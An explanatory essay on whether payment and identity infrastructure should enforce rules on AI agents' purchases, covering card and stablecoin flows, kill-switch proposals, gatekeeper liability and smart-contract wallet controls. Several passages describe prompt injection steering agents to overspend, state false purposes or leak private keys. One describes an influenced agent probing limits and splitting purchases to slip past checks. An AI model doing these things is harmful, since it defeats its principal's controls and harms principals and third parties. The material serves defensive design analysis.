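# Whether payment and identity infrastructure should enforce rules on transactions made by autonomous agents

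## How payments are regulated and what changes when software pays

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and acts toward a goal with little human input. Companies now let agents pay for things by giving them stand-in card numbers, logins to payment accounts, or keys to blockchain wallets. The agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that set it to work. A household might use an agent to look for cheaper broadband and flights, while a company might use one to buy data and computing power all day.

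Money moves over payment rails, which include card networks, bank transfer systems and blockchains. Principals and their agents reach a rail through a wallet, which is software or an account that holds the keys or credentials needed to pay. Engineers designed most of these systems to check only whether an instruction is genuine and whether there is money to cover it. Most rules on what people may do with their money are enforced outside these systems. Legislatures write the rules, and regulators and courts apply them to people and firms, often long after the money has moved. Now that software can shop, some central bank staff and engineers have proposed moving part of that enforcement into the wallet, the identity system or the rail, so that a forbidden purchase fails before any money moves. How far that could work depends largely on what these systems check today.

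### A card purchase and a stablecoin transfer

Suppose a firm gives an agent $500 to rent computing power, and the agent uses the firm's card to rent machines from a cloud company for $40. The bank that issued the card is called the issuer. The cloud company's bank or payment processor is called the acquirer. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two.

The agent enters the card details at the checkout, and the acquirer sends an authorisation request over the network to the issuer. The request carries the card number (or a token standing in for it), the amount, an identifier for the seller and a four-digit code for the seller's line of business. Often it also carries a one-time cryptographic code, which shows that the credential is genuine. The issuer's computers check whether the card is live, whether any cryptographic code matches, whether there is $40 of credit left and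 whether the purchase resembles fraud. They approve or decline the request within a second or two. Later, the issuer pays the acquirer and the acquirer pays the seller, less fees.

That exchange leaves out a great deal. The request ordinarily doesn't list the items bought, so the issuer learns that the firm paid $40 to a cloud company and little else. Nobody checks at that moment whether the price is fair or the machines work. Contract law, consumer law and ultimately the courts deal with those questions. Regulators licensed the bank years earlier, and the bank met its duty to identify its customer, known as know your customer (KYC), when the firm opened its account. The payment system handles only part of a refund. The firm can dispute the charge, and the issuer can pull the $40 back through the network, but the right to do so comes from statute and the network's contracts, and a person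 may have to read the evidence.

The agent could instead pay the same $40 in a stablecoin, a blockchain token meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. Tokens are held at an address, and whoever has the address's private key, a long secret number, can move them. The wallet creates a transaction that lists the token, the amount, the recipient's address, the maximum fee and a sequence number that prevents the transaction from being replayed, then signs it with the key. The computers that maintain the blockchain check that the signature matches the address, that the sequence number is the next in order and that the address can cover the fee. The token's smart contract, a program on the blockchain that runs automatically and can hold or move tokens, checks that the balance is at least $40. If every check passes, the contract subtracts 40 from the payer's balance and adds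 40 to the recipient's.

A stablecoin payment has fewer of these protections. The address has no name attached, no acquirer has vetted the seller, and there is no issuing bank to reverse the charge. To get its money back, the firm has to persuade the cloud company to return it or sue. Licensing and KYC apply where money enters or leaves the token system, to the company that issues the stablecoin and to the exchanges where people swap tokens for money in a bank.

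*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a staff note from the International Monetary Fund, describes both systems as deterministic, meaning that transactions follow preset rules and either succeed or fail. AI has helped check transactions for decades (banks were using neural networks to score them for fraud in the 1990s), but until recently a person still started each payment or set it up in advance.

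Moving money and enforcing law are only partly separate, though. Banks compare names with sanctions lists, the official registers of people and firms with whom governments forbid business, and a match can stop a payment. They also watch for money laundering and report suspicious activity. Even on blockchains, the issuers of the largest dollar stablecoins can freeze tokens at particular addresses. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that sanctions lists and regulatory thresholds come from human judgement and policy, but once they exist, a fixed and reproducible procedure can enforce them. Payment systems therefore already enforce some public law, most easily where it has been reduced to a list or a number. Money laundering is harder to handle this way, so software mostly flags activity for a person to assess.

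### What agents change

The largest change is probably to consent. When a person clicks "buy", the instruction is nearly identical to what they want. An agent instead gets an objective and some constraints. Davidovic and Tourpe give the example of a buyer who tells an agent to get the latest book on some topic, whenever it appears, from whichever platform has the best price. They call this a shift from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". A valid credential still shows that the principal gave the agent access, but no longer shows that the principal wanted this book at this price. The payments consultant Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, splits the merchant's question of who placed an order into three: which agent this is, who it acts for, and whether that person told it to do this. Proposed checks on those points are called "know your agent", or KYA.

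The big consumer products still require the user to approve each purchase. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, pay through a wallet that requires a security check every time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Meta's agent, Muse, also needs approval for each purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). But OpenAI expects users in time to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to a company statement quoted in Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

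Besides convenience, the risk of careless approval is a reason to expect that move. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worry that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex. A fingerprint on the fortieth request of the week is weak evidence that the user read it. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and lets low-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them.

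Payments also get faster, smaller and more numerous. Munday writes in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, on the Bank of England's staff blog, that agents may negotiate, pay, return and refund faster than any person could, and may break one job into many tiny purchases. An agent that rents machines by the minute, or pays for each database query, could make thousands of payments in a day, and having a person check each one would cost more than the purchase itself. Munday also worries that agents are less predictable than payment systems. A payment system produces the same result from the same input, but an agent may phrase a request differently each time or retry in unexpected ways, so the system could receive floods of requests, odd data or payments nobody intended.

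Munday reports a four-step scale from Visa for how much of a payment agents handle. At the first step, agents recommend products. At the second, they start payments that the user verifies. At the third, they pay on their own under preset rules, and at the fourth, they manage payments from start to finish and deal with other agents. Muse and Dots, as sold in late 2026, appear to be at the second step. Much of the case for new controls is based on the third and fourth.

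Agents are also hard to punish. Birch observes that they have no money, rights or liabilities, at least so far. Most law works on people and firms because they can lose a licence, savings or liberty, and an agent has none of these. If a payment company blocks one agent, its operator can start another copy under fresh credentials, perhaps within minutes. Munday insists that whoever deploys an agent remains legally responsible for what it does. This seems right as a starting point, although the law has not settled who bears the loss from an agent's errors. In practice, deployers can be held responsible only if someone can find them.

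*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) contrasts ordinary finance with public blockchains. In ordinary finance, somebody must open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks, and agree who is liable before a software agent can act as a counterparty. On a public blockchain, software can control an address and deal with financial programs directly, without such an account. Gong does not think this makes blockchains safer or better, only that the technical means to experiment already exist. By Gong's definition, even a simple script may count as a financial agent if it has authority over a wallet, but a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create obligations does not.

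The gap is older than AI, since people have always been able to hold keys without accounts. If the firm bought its agent's tokens on an exchange, the exchange will normally have checked the firm. But an agent can also earn tokens by selling services to other agents, and those tokens don't have to go through any such check. Protocols such as x402, which began at Coinbase as an open way for software to pay for web services, make that kind of trade easier.

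### How many people use paying agents

In April 2026 Davidovic and Tourpe described adoption as early and limited. Meta's AI assistant, Muse, went on sale in the United States and Canada on 8 September. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported from Meta's earnings call that more than 10 million people had set up an agent by 21 October and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, the average purchase was over $200, and Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise credit limits in the first week. By 9 November the total had passed 11 million, according to Ingham (2026), in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*. These are Meta's own numbers, and the totals count everyone who set up an agent, whether or not they bought anything with it.

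Muse pays through Link, Stripe's consumer wallet. Stripe says more than a million businesses accept Link directly. For other businesses, Link issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase, so a shop can sell to Muse without preparing for agents. Konrad reported in *Data* (2026) that Link served about 200 different agents by mid-October, up from about 70 in September. Agents were still a small part of Link's business, which had 300 million users overall.

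OpenAI started later and more cautiously. It released Dots in September to people paying $100 a month, and on 2 December opened them to $20 subscribers and to Europe, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, by OpenAI's count, but far fewer can pay through an agent. The wallet launched on 13 November for some American subscribers. In December OpenAI extended it to eligible American users on the $20 plan, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户* (凤凰网, 2026).

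The card networks also have live transactions. Birch reports that Visa announced agent purchases across Europe in July with more than 30 issuers and merchants, and that Mastercard says all its European issuers can now handle its Agent Pay service. The Mastercard figure doesn't show how many people have used the service. According to Steele, some sellers are resisting: Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse from its site, and United Airlines announced limits on agents in November. Overall, consumer agents that pay have reached millions of people within a few months, nearly all of them in North America, and a human approves the purchase in nearly all cases.

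### Principal's limits, payment-law duties and conduct rules

The phrase "rules for agents" covers quite different kinds of rule, and the case for building them into wallets or payment rails is much stronger for some than for others. The firm with $500 to spend on computing power faces every kind.

The $500 cap is a principal's limit, a bound that a principal sets on its own agent. A list of approved sellers would be another. Such limits are easy to enforce. The wallet keeps a running total of what the agent has spent and refuses any payment that would take the total above $500. After the first $40, the agent has $460 left, even if a seller's website persuades it to try to spend more. Hardly anyone objects to this limit, since the firm set it for its own benefit and can raise it if it gets in the way. But a wallet can enforce only some of what a principal wants. It can't enforce "get good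 value", for example, because the amount and the seller's name aren't enough to determine whether a purchase is good value.

Payment-law duties are the legal duties already attached to payments, such as identity checks, sanctions screening and refund rights. The firm's bank can use a screening list to check whether the cloud company is under sanctions. There is now little dispute over whether banks should enforce such rules, because the law requires them to. The open questions are whose identity to check when software places the order and what to do about a wallet with no bank behind it. A check is also only as reliable as the information it uses. Birch calls an agent's credential "a well-signed statement about nobody" if the chain of authority behind the agent begins with a shell company.

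Conduct rules are legal or safety rules on what an agent may do or buy, beyond its principal's limits and the duties of payment law. An example is a ban on renting computers to break into other people's systems. Suppose one firm's agent spends $40 at a cloud company on machines to sort customer emails, and another firm's agent spends $40 at the same company on machines to guess strangers' passwords. Both purchases are within budget, and the seller is not on any blocklist. Nothing in the payment requests distinguishes the two purposes, so a check that relies only on those requests has to pass both or block both. Better cryptography would not help, because the requests don't include what the machines will be used for.

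Some conduct rules avoid this problem. A ban on gambling by agents could use the code for the seller's line of business, which identifies casinos. Rules about how a purchase will be used need information from another source. The agent could attach a statement of purpose, but a dishonest principal can make it give a false one, and so can a stranger through prompt injection, which is text placed where an AI model will read it in order to change what the model does.

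Conduct rules also differ from spending limits in whom they protect. The firm wants its $500 limit, but it may not want a conduct rule, because the rule protects people who are not involved in the purchase, and the firm loses its machines if the check goes wrong. Someone other than the buyer has to write such a rule and answer for its mistakes. A wallet that keeps an agent within its budget is therefore poor evidence that a card network could, or should, police what the agent does with its purchases. When an agent buys computing, the cloud company is better placed to do this than anyone in the payment chain, since it can often see roughly what its machines are doing and can switch them off.

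## Theoretical arguments for and against enforcement by intermediaries

Although payment companies see little of what an agent's purchases are for, some people want to control agents through them because a payment is one of the few things an agent does that a third party can stop. Denton, who works in the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division, made this argument in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank's staff blog. The blog carries its writers' views, not the Bank's.

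### Denton's proposal

Denton starts from governments' efforts to restrain advanced AI, which have focused mostly on the chips that train it because these are easy to detect, count and withhold, and their supply chain is concentrated. But controls on training don't govern what people do with a finished model, which becomes more capable when someone gives it tools. Money is an unusually broad tool because an agent that can pay can hire people for work it can't do, rent computers to run copies of itself, or buy advertising to change what people think about AI.

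Denton argues that payments share the properties that make chips a good point of control. Every payment has an amount, so payments can be measured. Agents are likely to rely on a small number of large networks and processors, which can detect payments as they happen and exclude a payer by refusing service. An agent that depends on Visa, Stripe or SWIFT (the network through which banks send one another payment instructions) would lose most of its reach if they cut it off, so withdrawing access could work as a "kill switch". Regulators could also restore access, or relax the rules if fears about agents turn out to be overstated. Denton calls this "reversible unhobbling". "Unhobbling" is the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's word for making a finished model more capable without much extra computing power, for example by giving it tools.

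The post lists five possible regulations:

- Owners would have to register wallets that agents control.
- Firms would manage more tightly the software interfaces through which agents reach payment services.
- Agent wallets would carry restrictions on purpose, or caps on the number or value of payments.
- Payment firms would flag unusual activity by agents and escalate it.
- Authorities would set up in advance the power to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

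These rules would bind only agents, and people would keep their freedom over their own accounts. Denton calls the result a two-tiered financial system and leaves open who would run it. Central banks might hold the emergency powers where financial stability is at stake, consumer regulators might keep the register, and industry bodies might set the interface standards. Alternatively, a new authority could do all three.

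One objection to enforcement through payment infrastructure is that agents can use crypto instead. Denton replies that most important economic activity, such as procurement and hiring, still runs through regulated finance, and that an agent paid in tokens has to use an exchange to convert them into ordinary money. Denton also expects blockchains to develop their own hubs, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers. Denton qualifies the reply with "at least at present" and concedes that crypto may need new kinds of control, perhaps through identity systems or smart contract design.

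The comparison with chips has two weaknesses. First, a payment is easy to detect, but it may be hard to tell whether an agent made it. If a principal gives an agent an ordinary card number, the issuer receives much the same request as it would from a person. A two-tiered system therefore needs some way to tell agents from people, and the principals with the most to hide have the most reason to keep their agents in the human tier. Second, a company that loses access to advanced chips may need months or years to replace them, whereas a blocked agent can soon return with new credentials. A ban must apply to the principal to have much effect, so Denton's proposal depends heavily on identifying principals.

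The information needed to enforce the five regulations also differs. A payment firm can apply a cap using only a running total, provided it can add up all the wallets belonging to one principal. To apply a purpose restriction, the firm needs information that the payment request doesn't contain.

### Network hubs and agent infrastructure

Denton takes the idea of the chokepoint from political science. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied how states use economic networks against one another, and they argue that networks tend to become centralised without anyone planning it. A new bank gains most by joining the messaging network that other banks already use, which makes that network more valuable to the next bank. It then becomes hard for any bank to leave unless they all leave together. SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, and by 2016 it carried more than 6.5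 billion messages a year for about 11,000 institutions.

A state with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get SWIFT's records. SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia, which made this easier. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, barred SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran later made reconnection a priority in the negotiations over its nuclear programme.

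Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a hub for enforcement only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. The United States could collect enormous amounts of internet traffic, but it had few legal means of making its technology companies cut other countries off, and it also saw commercial and political advantages in an open internet. For agents, this means that somebody must have the legal power to tell a card network which agents to refuse.

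The Iranian case is good evidence that a hub can exclude names on a list, but much weaker evidence that it can control agents' conduct. In Iran, 19 banks and 25 other institutions used SWIFT in 2010, and a national bank can't quickly return under a new name. SWIFT also didn't have to decide what any particular payment was for.

Farrell and Newman also give reasons to expect chokepoints to weaken with use. Countries that fear exclusion start to build alternatives, as Russia did after Western governments threatened to remove it from SWIFT. A blockchain ledger could also weaken a hub because it needs no central operator. Some markets, such as oil, have many suppliers and no single point of control. Denton relies on the tendency of networks to form hubs and says less about how users tend to leave once someone uses the hub against them. Both tendencies seem real, and which one is stronger depends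 on how much of what an agent needs it can buy outside the hub.

The five regulations draw on a different literature, about systems outside the agent that shape what it can do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares AI safety with road safety. Training a model to behave well resembles driver training, while infrastructure resembles traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which work on good and bad drivers alike. The paper gives infrastructure three functions: attributing actions to agents and their users, shaping agents' dealings with others, and detecting and remedying harm.

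Some of Chan and colleagues' designs are close to Denton's. An "agent channel" would carry agents' traffic separately from everyone else's, so that a service could close the channel during an incident without locking people out. Chan and colleagues admit that separation may be hard, because agents can write ordinary software to interact with services for them. They suggest attracting agents with faster access and simpler interfaces. That would probably work when an agent's owner wants convenience, but much less well when the owner wants to avoid the channel's rules.

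Chan and colleagues claim less for these tools than Denton does for payments. They call infrastructure "a platform for policies and norms" and say that linking an agent to a person doesn't settle who should pay for the agent's mistakes. They also warn about lock-in, which complicates Denton's promise of reversibility. A regulator could restore one agent's access in an afternoon, but removing a system of checks that thousands of merchants and wallets depend on would take far longer. Chan and colleagues' example of lock-in is the protocol that internet providers use to tell one another where to send traffic. It has no built-in way to verify routes, and in 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally brought it down worldwide. Even so, providers have been slow to adopt a version that can verify routes.

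### When penalties fail

Economists have a more general reason for enforcing rules through intermediaries, which is that punishment after the fact sometimes can't deter. Suppose someone can gain $10,000 by using an agent to commit fraud, and faces a 50% chance of a $50,000 fine. The expected penalty is $25,000, so a person who cares only about money leaves the fraud alone. If the same person has only $5,000 that a court can collect, the expected penalty falls to $2,500 and the fraud pays. In general, misconduct is unprofitable when

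p × min(F, A) > G

where p is the chance of punishment, F is the fine, A is the wrongdoer's collectable assets and G is the gain. Once the fine is larger than the assets, raising it further changes nothing. Better policing doesn't rescue the example either, since certain punishment would still cost only $5,000. This is a simple version of the problem that Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed for accidents, in which the people who cause harm can't pay for all of it.

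Offenders who can't be found pose a different problem from those who can't pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish between limited assets, which cap liability, and the disappearance of some defendants, which reduces it proportionally. If the chance of punishment in the example falls from 50% to 10% and the offender is rich, the expected penalty is $5,000 and the fraud is profitable. A fine of $150,000 would restore deterrence by raising the expected penalty to $15,000. A court can therefore offset a low chance of capture with a larger fine, but only if the offender can pay it. An anonymous wallet with a small balance defeats both remedies, because its owner is hard to find and the balance is all that anyone can seize.

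Blocking a harmful transaction avoids the need to collect a penalty afterward. Kesari and co-authors describe how enforcers who can't reach cybercriminals turn to "deterrence by denial" and go after the third parties that criminal businesses need. Denial deters less, however, when offenders lose little on a failed attempt. Suppose the owner of the $5,000 faces a payment system that blocks 80% of fraudulent attempts, so that it takes five attempts on average to succeed. A completed fraud is still worth $7,500 after the expected penalty, so an average attempt is worth $1,500, and the fraudster should keep trying. If the fraudster only has to get a new credential after each blocked attempt, the system has mainly slowed the fraud down. If each attempt costs $2,000, perhaps because the offender loses a deposit or an identity that was expensive to establish, an average attempt loses money. Because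 agents can retry thousands of times, the cost of a failed attempt may matter as much as the accuracy of the check.

Whether the law should make an intermediary responsible is a further question. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when to impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor profit most from it, but could prevent it. Lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud are the standard examples. Kraakman's answer has four conditions:

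1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers don't deter it.
2. Potential gatekeepers have too little private incentive to prevent it on their own.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

All four conditions have to hold, and for agents that make payments, whether they do depends on the kind of rule. If a prompt injection makes an agent overspend its owner's budget, the attacker may be impossible to find, so penalties are a weak deterrent, and a wallet can detect the overspending at almost no cost. But wallet companies already have a commercial reason to stop it, because customers leave wallets that lose their money. The case for making these companies liable is therefore modest, even though the control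 is useful.

Another agent might rent computers to break into strangers' systems. The harm is serious, and the renter may be anonymous. The payment company has little incentive to intervene, because it earns a fee while the victims bear the loss. The difficulties here are reliability and cost, since the payment company doesn't know what the computers are for, and a renter it refuses may find a seller that takes tokens. Kraakman's conditions therefore also favour the cloud company as gatekeeper.

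Some evidence suggests that markets have underprovided governance for agents. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) scored a large network of autonomous agents against 64 functions that a stable society needs, according to one sociological theory, and found public evidence for at most 19% of them. It found the same pattern in payment protocols and wallets built for agents, which had plenty of technical machinery but little active governance. The 19% figure deserves some caution because it depends largely on the choice of theory, and because Ruan works for a foundation that promotes its own token and governance system.

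### Neutral rails and liable principals

SWIFT once argued that payment networks should be neutral. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. According to Farrell and Newman, SWIFT refused, saying that it only carried messages, much like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks on either side of a payment.

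SWIFT denied the French post office access to its network because the post office wasn't a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopolistic position in international payment messages, and SWIFT had to open its network. The reasoning behind that ruling is probably the best argument for keeping payment networks neutral. A customer refused by one shop can go to another, but a dominant payment network may put a customer out of business by refusing them. Concentration makes payment networks more effective at enforcing rules, but it also increases the damage from a mistaken refusal.

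The other worry is that private companies would decide which transactions to allow. Payment companies have cut off lawful but unpopular customers before. A company that fears regulators will also tend to refuse doubtful payments, since it loses a small fee by refusing and risks a large penalty by accepting. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, sees promise in making large firms police others, because regulators are short of resources, but warns that a badly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". A buyer whose payment is refused may never learn which rule the company applied, or have anyone to appeal to.

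Financial firms cannot be strictly neutral, because sanctions and money-laundering law already require them to refuse some payments. A more defensible position is that payment systems should refuse what public law clearly forbids and process everything else. They would then enforce sanctions lists and, if a legislature passed one, a ban on gambling by agents, but a card network could not decide by itself to stop agents from buying a lawful product. Constitutional limits on government pressure also matter, because officials can sometimes persuade a nervous company to impose restrictions they could not legally order. How much weight neutrality deserves depends largely on whether a refused payer can use another service and whether errors can be corrected quickly.

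If payment and identity systems stay neutral, the law can still act against principals. This has an advantage over gatekeeping because the principal usually knows what the agent is for and the payment company doesn't. It is also fairly easy with the consumer products now on sale, since someone who shops through Muse or Dots has an account and a payment card, and usually has more to lose than the price of one purchase. Legal penalties should deter such people, so policing them through the payment system as well would add cost for little gain.

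Chan and colleagues argue that if payment systems made it easy to reverse an agent's mistakes, users would have less reason to supervise their agents, and developers would have less reason to build good oversight. Whoever runs the reversals would bear the losses from this carelessness. They suggest treating reversal like insurance, with premiums or deductibles, so that the user bears part of the loss. The same reasoning applies to blocking, since a principal who trusts the card network to catch every bad purchase has less reason to set careful limits.

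Liability fails where principals are poor or hidden, but there are remedies short of checking each payment. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers requiring people to prove that they can pay before they take part in a risky activity. In the example, an operator who had to post $20,000 would face an expected penalty of $10,000, equal to the gain, so any larger deposit would deter. Such requirements also keep out honest people with few assets, perhaps including the small traders for whom a cheap agent is most useful. Compulsory insurance is less restrictive but works well only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they can't, careful and careless operators pay the same premium and have less incentive to take care.

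Asset requirements also need an enforcer, because someone has to check that the agent's operator has posted the deposit before the agent starts paying. The wallet and the payment company are the natural places to do this, so liability and infrastructure are less opposed than they first appear. An identity system that reliably connects an agent to a solvent principal may be more useful for ordinary liability than for blocking transactions. The payment company would have to verify a fact about the principal, which is much easier than judging a purchase.

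### Legal judgment and code

Another objection is that software can enforce rules too rigidly. Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates behaviour much as law does, by making some actions possible and others impossible. He worried that this control can be too effective, as when copy protection prevents uses of a book or song that copyright law allows, without giving the user a chance to object. James Grimmelmann developed the point in *Regulation by Software* (2005). Legal rules range from precise ones, such as a speed limit, to open standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably. Rules enforced by software are at the precise end because a programmer has to decide in advance how the software will treat every case.

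A fixed check on payments can't by itself enforce a conduct rule for agents that depends on facts outside the payment data. Suppose a law forbids agents to buy tools for breaking into computers. A security company buys such a tool to test a client's network with the client's permission, and a thief buys the same tool. A court can examine the contract and question witnesses to decide whether the permission was genuine. A fixed check has only the product and price to go on, and these are the same for both purchases. The programmer can block both, allow both, or require a certificate, in which case somebody outside the payment system has to judge who deserves one. Chan and colleagues describe a related limit on smart contracts, which can't enforce an agreement about, say, the condition of a building without a reliable source of information about it.

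Modern AI weakens this objection somewhat. A language model can read a contract and weigh context in a way that the software of 1999 or 2005 couldn't, so a wallet could use one to check whether a purchase looks lawful. Davidovic and Tourpe would still keep such models away from the final decision, because even a model set to behave predictably doesn't guarantee the same result for the same payment, or a decision that lawyers can interpret. It may also be open to the same prompt injection as the agent it checks. Fixed code misses context, but its results are reproducible, and it is easier to audit and harder to fool.

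Another answer is to add a court, as Ruan (2026) proposes in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*. The proposed blockchain system has separate branches for writing rules, carrying out tasks and judging results. Smart contracts would enforce what Ruan calls "machine law", and an independent process would check an agent's work before any irreversible step, sending hard cases to a judicial body that participants govern through the blockchain. This goes well beyond Denton's proposal, since nearly all of an agent's dealings would take place inside the system. It also leaves much of the problem of judgment unsolved. Grimmelmann's objection would apply to any software that decided disputes, while human judges would have to keep up with agents that make thousands of payments a day. Ruan's worked case of cross-border settlement doesn't test how real disputes would go.

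Bad actors may escape any of these controls by moving to other rails. The people a conduct rule is meant to stop have the strongest reason to move, while honest users stay and bear the delays and mistaken refusals. Enforcement can still help, because moving takes effort and a fraudster who must find sellers that accept tokens has fewer targets than one with a working card. Denton argues that enforcement needn't be perfect, so long as it adds enough friction. But the objection is strongest for the misconduct that would justify the most intrusive controls, and whether the friction is enough has to be measured.

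### The IMF's three layers

Davidovic and Tourpe offer a design between full neutrality and rules everywhere. They divide an agent's payment into three layers and ask what kind of software belongs in each. They present the division as a way to think about design and say their note doesn't prescribe policy.

In the intent layer, the agent interprets its instructions, compares sellers and proposes a purchase. Its behaviour here can be adaptive and unpredictable because nothing it does moves money. In the authorisation layer, fixed rules determine whether the purchase may go ahead. These include the principal's limits, recorded in a signed mandate, and identity checks, sanctions screening and fraud controls. The settlement layer then moves the money exactly as instructed.

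An agent given $500 by a firm to buy computing power would pick a cloud company and propose to pay it $40. The authorisation layer would check that the mandate covers computing, that the total stays under $500 and that the seller isn't under sanctions. If the proposal passed, settlement would transfer exactly $40. Otherwise, the system would reject the proposal or return it to the agent for revision.

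Keeping settlement simple helps banks and merchants know when a payment is final. Checking an agent's motives at that stage would make every payment less certain. Davidovic and Tourpe accept that limited agent functions could run at settlement but would exclude them to protect accountability and finality. They are also more cautious than Denton about kill switches, because a central switch can become a single point of failure, and an attacker who triggered it could shut out legitimate users. They prefer controls spread across the payment chain, with graduated responses that contain a problem before a full shutdown is needed. Human approval can also cause problems, since a delay in one payment can leave another short of funds.

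Returning failed proposals for revision would let an honest agent correct a mistake, but an agent under an attacker's influence could use the responses to learn where the limits are, and then split a $600 purchase into smaller ones that each pass. The authorisation layer therefore has to track an agent's payments over time, preferably across wallets, which again requires knowing who the principal is.

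The layers are also more distinct on cards than on blockchains. A card issuer can decline a request well before the banks settle. With a stablecoin, the token's contract may check a freeze list and change the balances in the same transaction, which combines authorisation and settlement. An agent that holds an ordinary private key has no authorisation layer except what its owner installs. For such an agent, the fixed rules in the middle are optional unless the token's issuer or a seller requires them.

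The model also does not determine which conduct rules to enforce. It identifies a good place to enforce any rule that someone can state precisely and check with available information, such as the firm's $500 cap or a sanctions list. A ban on renting computers for break-ins would still need a trusted party to vouch for the purpose of the rental. The authorisation layer can check that party's signature, but not whether the party is right.

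## Designs that put rules into wallets and tokens

Engineers have already built much of the authorisation layer that Davidovic and Tourpe describe, mostly for blockchains. Some designs put rules in the agent's wallet, where they bind one agent for its principal's benefit. Others put rules in the token, where they bind everyone who holds it. Wallets suit spending limits, but rules that a payer might want to avoid are better placed in the token, because a principal can usually remove a rule from its own wallet but not from a token.

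### Private keys and allowances

The simplest way to let an agent pay in stablecoins is to give it the private key to an address. Gong considers this a poor fit for agents because whoever holds the key has complete control. If a web page leads the agent to send the whole balance to a stranger, or to reveal the key, the resulting transfer is as valid on the blockchain as the $40 payment the firm intended. The firm can't cancel a revealed key. It can only try to move the money to a new address before the thief does.

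Keeping only $500 at the address is an easy way to cap the loss, but the agent can still send the whole $500 to the wrong party in one payment, and the key never expires. The owner of an address can instead grant a token allowance, which lets another address take up to a set amount. Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, offers a version with a start date, an end date and a limit that resets after each period. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, distinguishes such allowances from controls in the wallet, which can check each request against a wider range of rules before it runs.

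### A wallet with a limited key

In a smart-contract wallet, the account is itself a program, and its owner can choose what counts as a valid instruction. Ethereum's *ERC-4337* is a standard for such accounts that works without any change to the blockchain's basic rules. Egyed, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ERC-6900*, proposed a common way to plug separate rules, called modules, into these accounts. Their proposal is still a draft, but companies already sell software based on it. With both standards, the firm's $40 payment would go roughly as follows:

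1. The firm creates the account, puts stablecoins in it and keeps the owner's key.
2. It creates a second key for the agent, known as a session key, and registers it on the account with an expiry date, a $500 cap and a list of approved sellers.
3. The agent writes a request to pay $40 and signs it with the session key.
4. A computer called a bundler tests the request and drops it if it fails. Otherwise the bundler packs it with other requests into one transaction and sends that to a shared contract, the EntryPoint.
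5. The EntryPoint calls the account's validation code, which checks the signature, the time window and whether this key may use this function. If validation fails, the payment does not run.
6. The EntryPoint then calls the account to make the payment. Small programs called hooks can run before and after it, for example to check the seller, the cap and the final balance. If a hook fails, the whole payment is undone.
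7. To dismiss the agent, the firm uses the owner's key to remove the session key.

The money stays at the same address. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes the result as conditional authority, meaning that someone who steals the session key can spend only what the rules allow. If the agent has already spent $40 of a $500 limit, the thief can spend at most $460, and only with approved sellers.

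The rules need careful writing, though. A stablecoin payment is a call to the token's contract, with the recipient's address inside the instruction. The allowlist in Alchemy's *Adding session keys to your Modular Account V2*, a guide from a company that sells wallet software, checks only the contract and the function. An agent allowed to transfer the stablecoin could therefore pay anyone, up to its cap. Restricting it to approved sellers requires a hook that also checks the recipient's address.

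An agent can exceed its budget because the EntryPoint validates all the requests in a bundle before it carries out any of them. Suppose an agent with a $500 budget has spent $470, and two requests for $20 arrive in one bundle. If the account checks each request against the recorded total during validation but updates that total only afterwards, it will calculate $490 both times and approve both requests, bringing the total to $510. To prevent this, the account has to check the total again when it pays, or reserve money for each request as it arrives. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, takes the second approach and counts outstanding reservations toward its daily, weekly and monthly budgets.

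*AESP* runs eight checks in a fixed order for each policy and approves a payment if any one policy allows it. This lets a firm keep a separate policy for emergencies, but the loosest policy then sets the real limit. If the ordinary policy allows $50 per payment and the emergency policy allows $300, the agent can make a $200 payment on an ordinary day.

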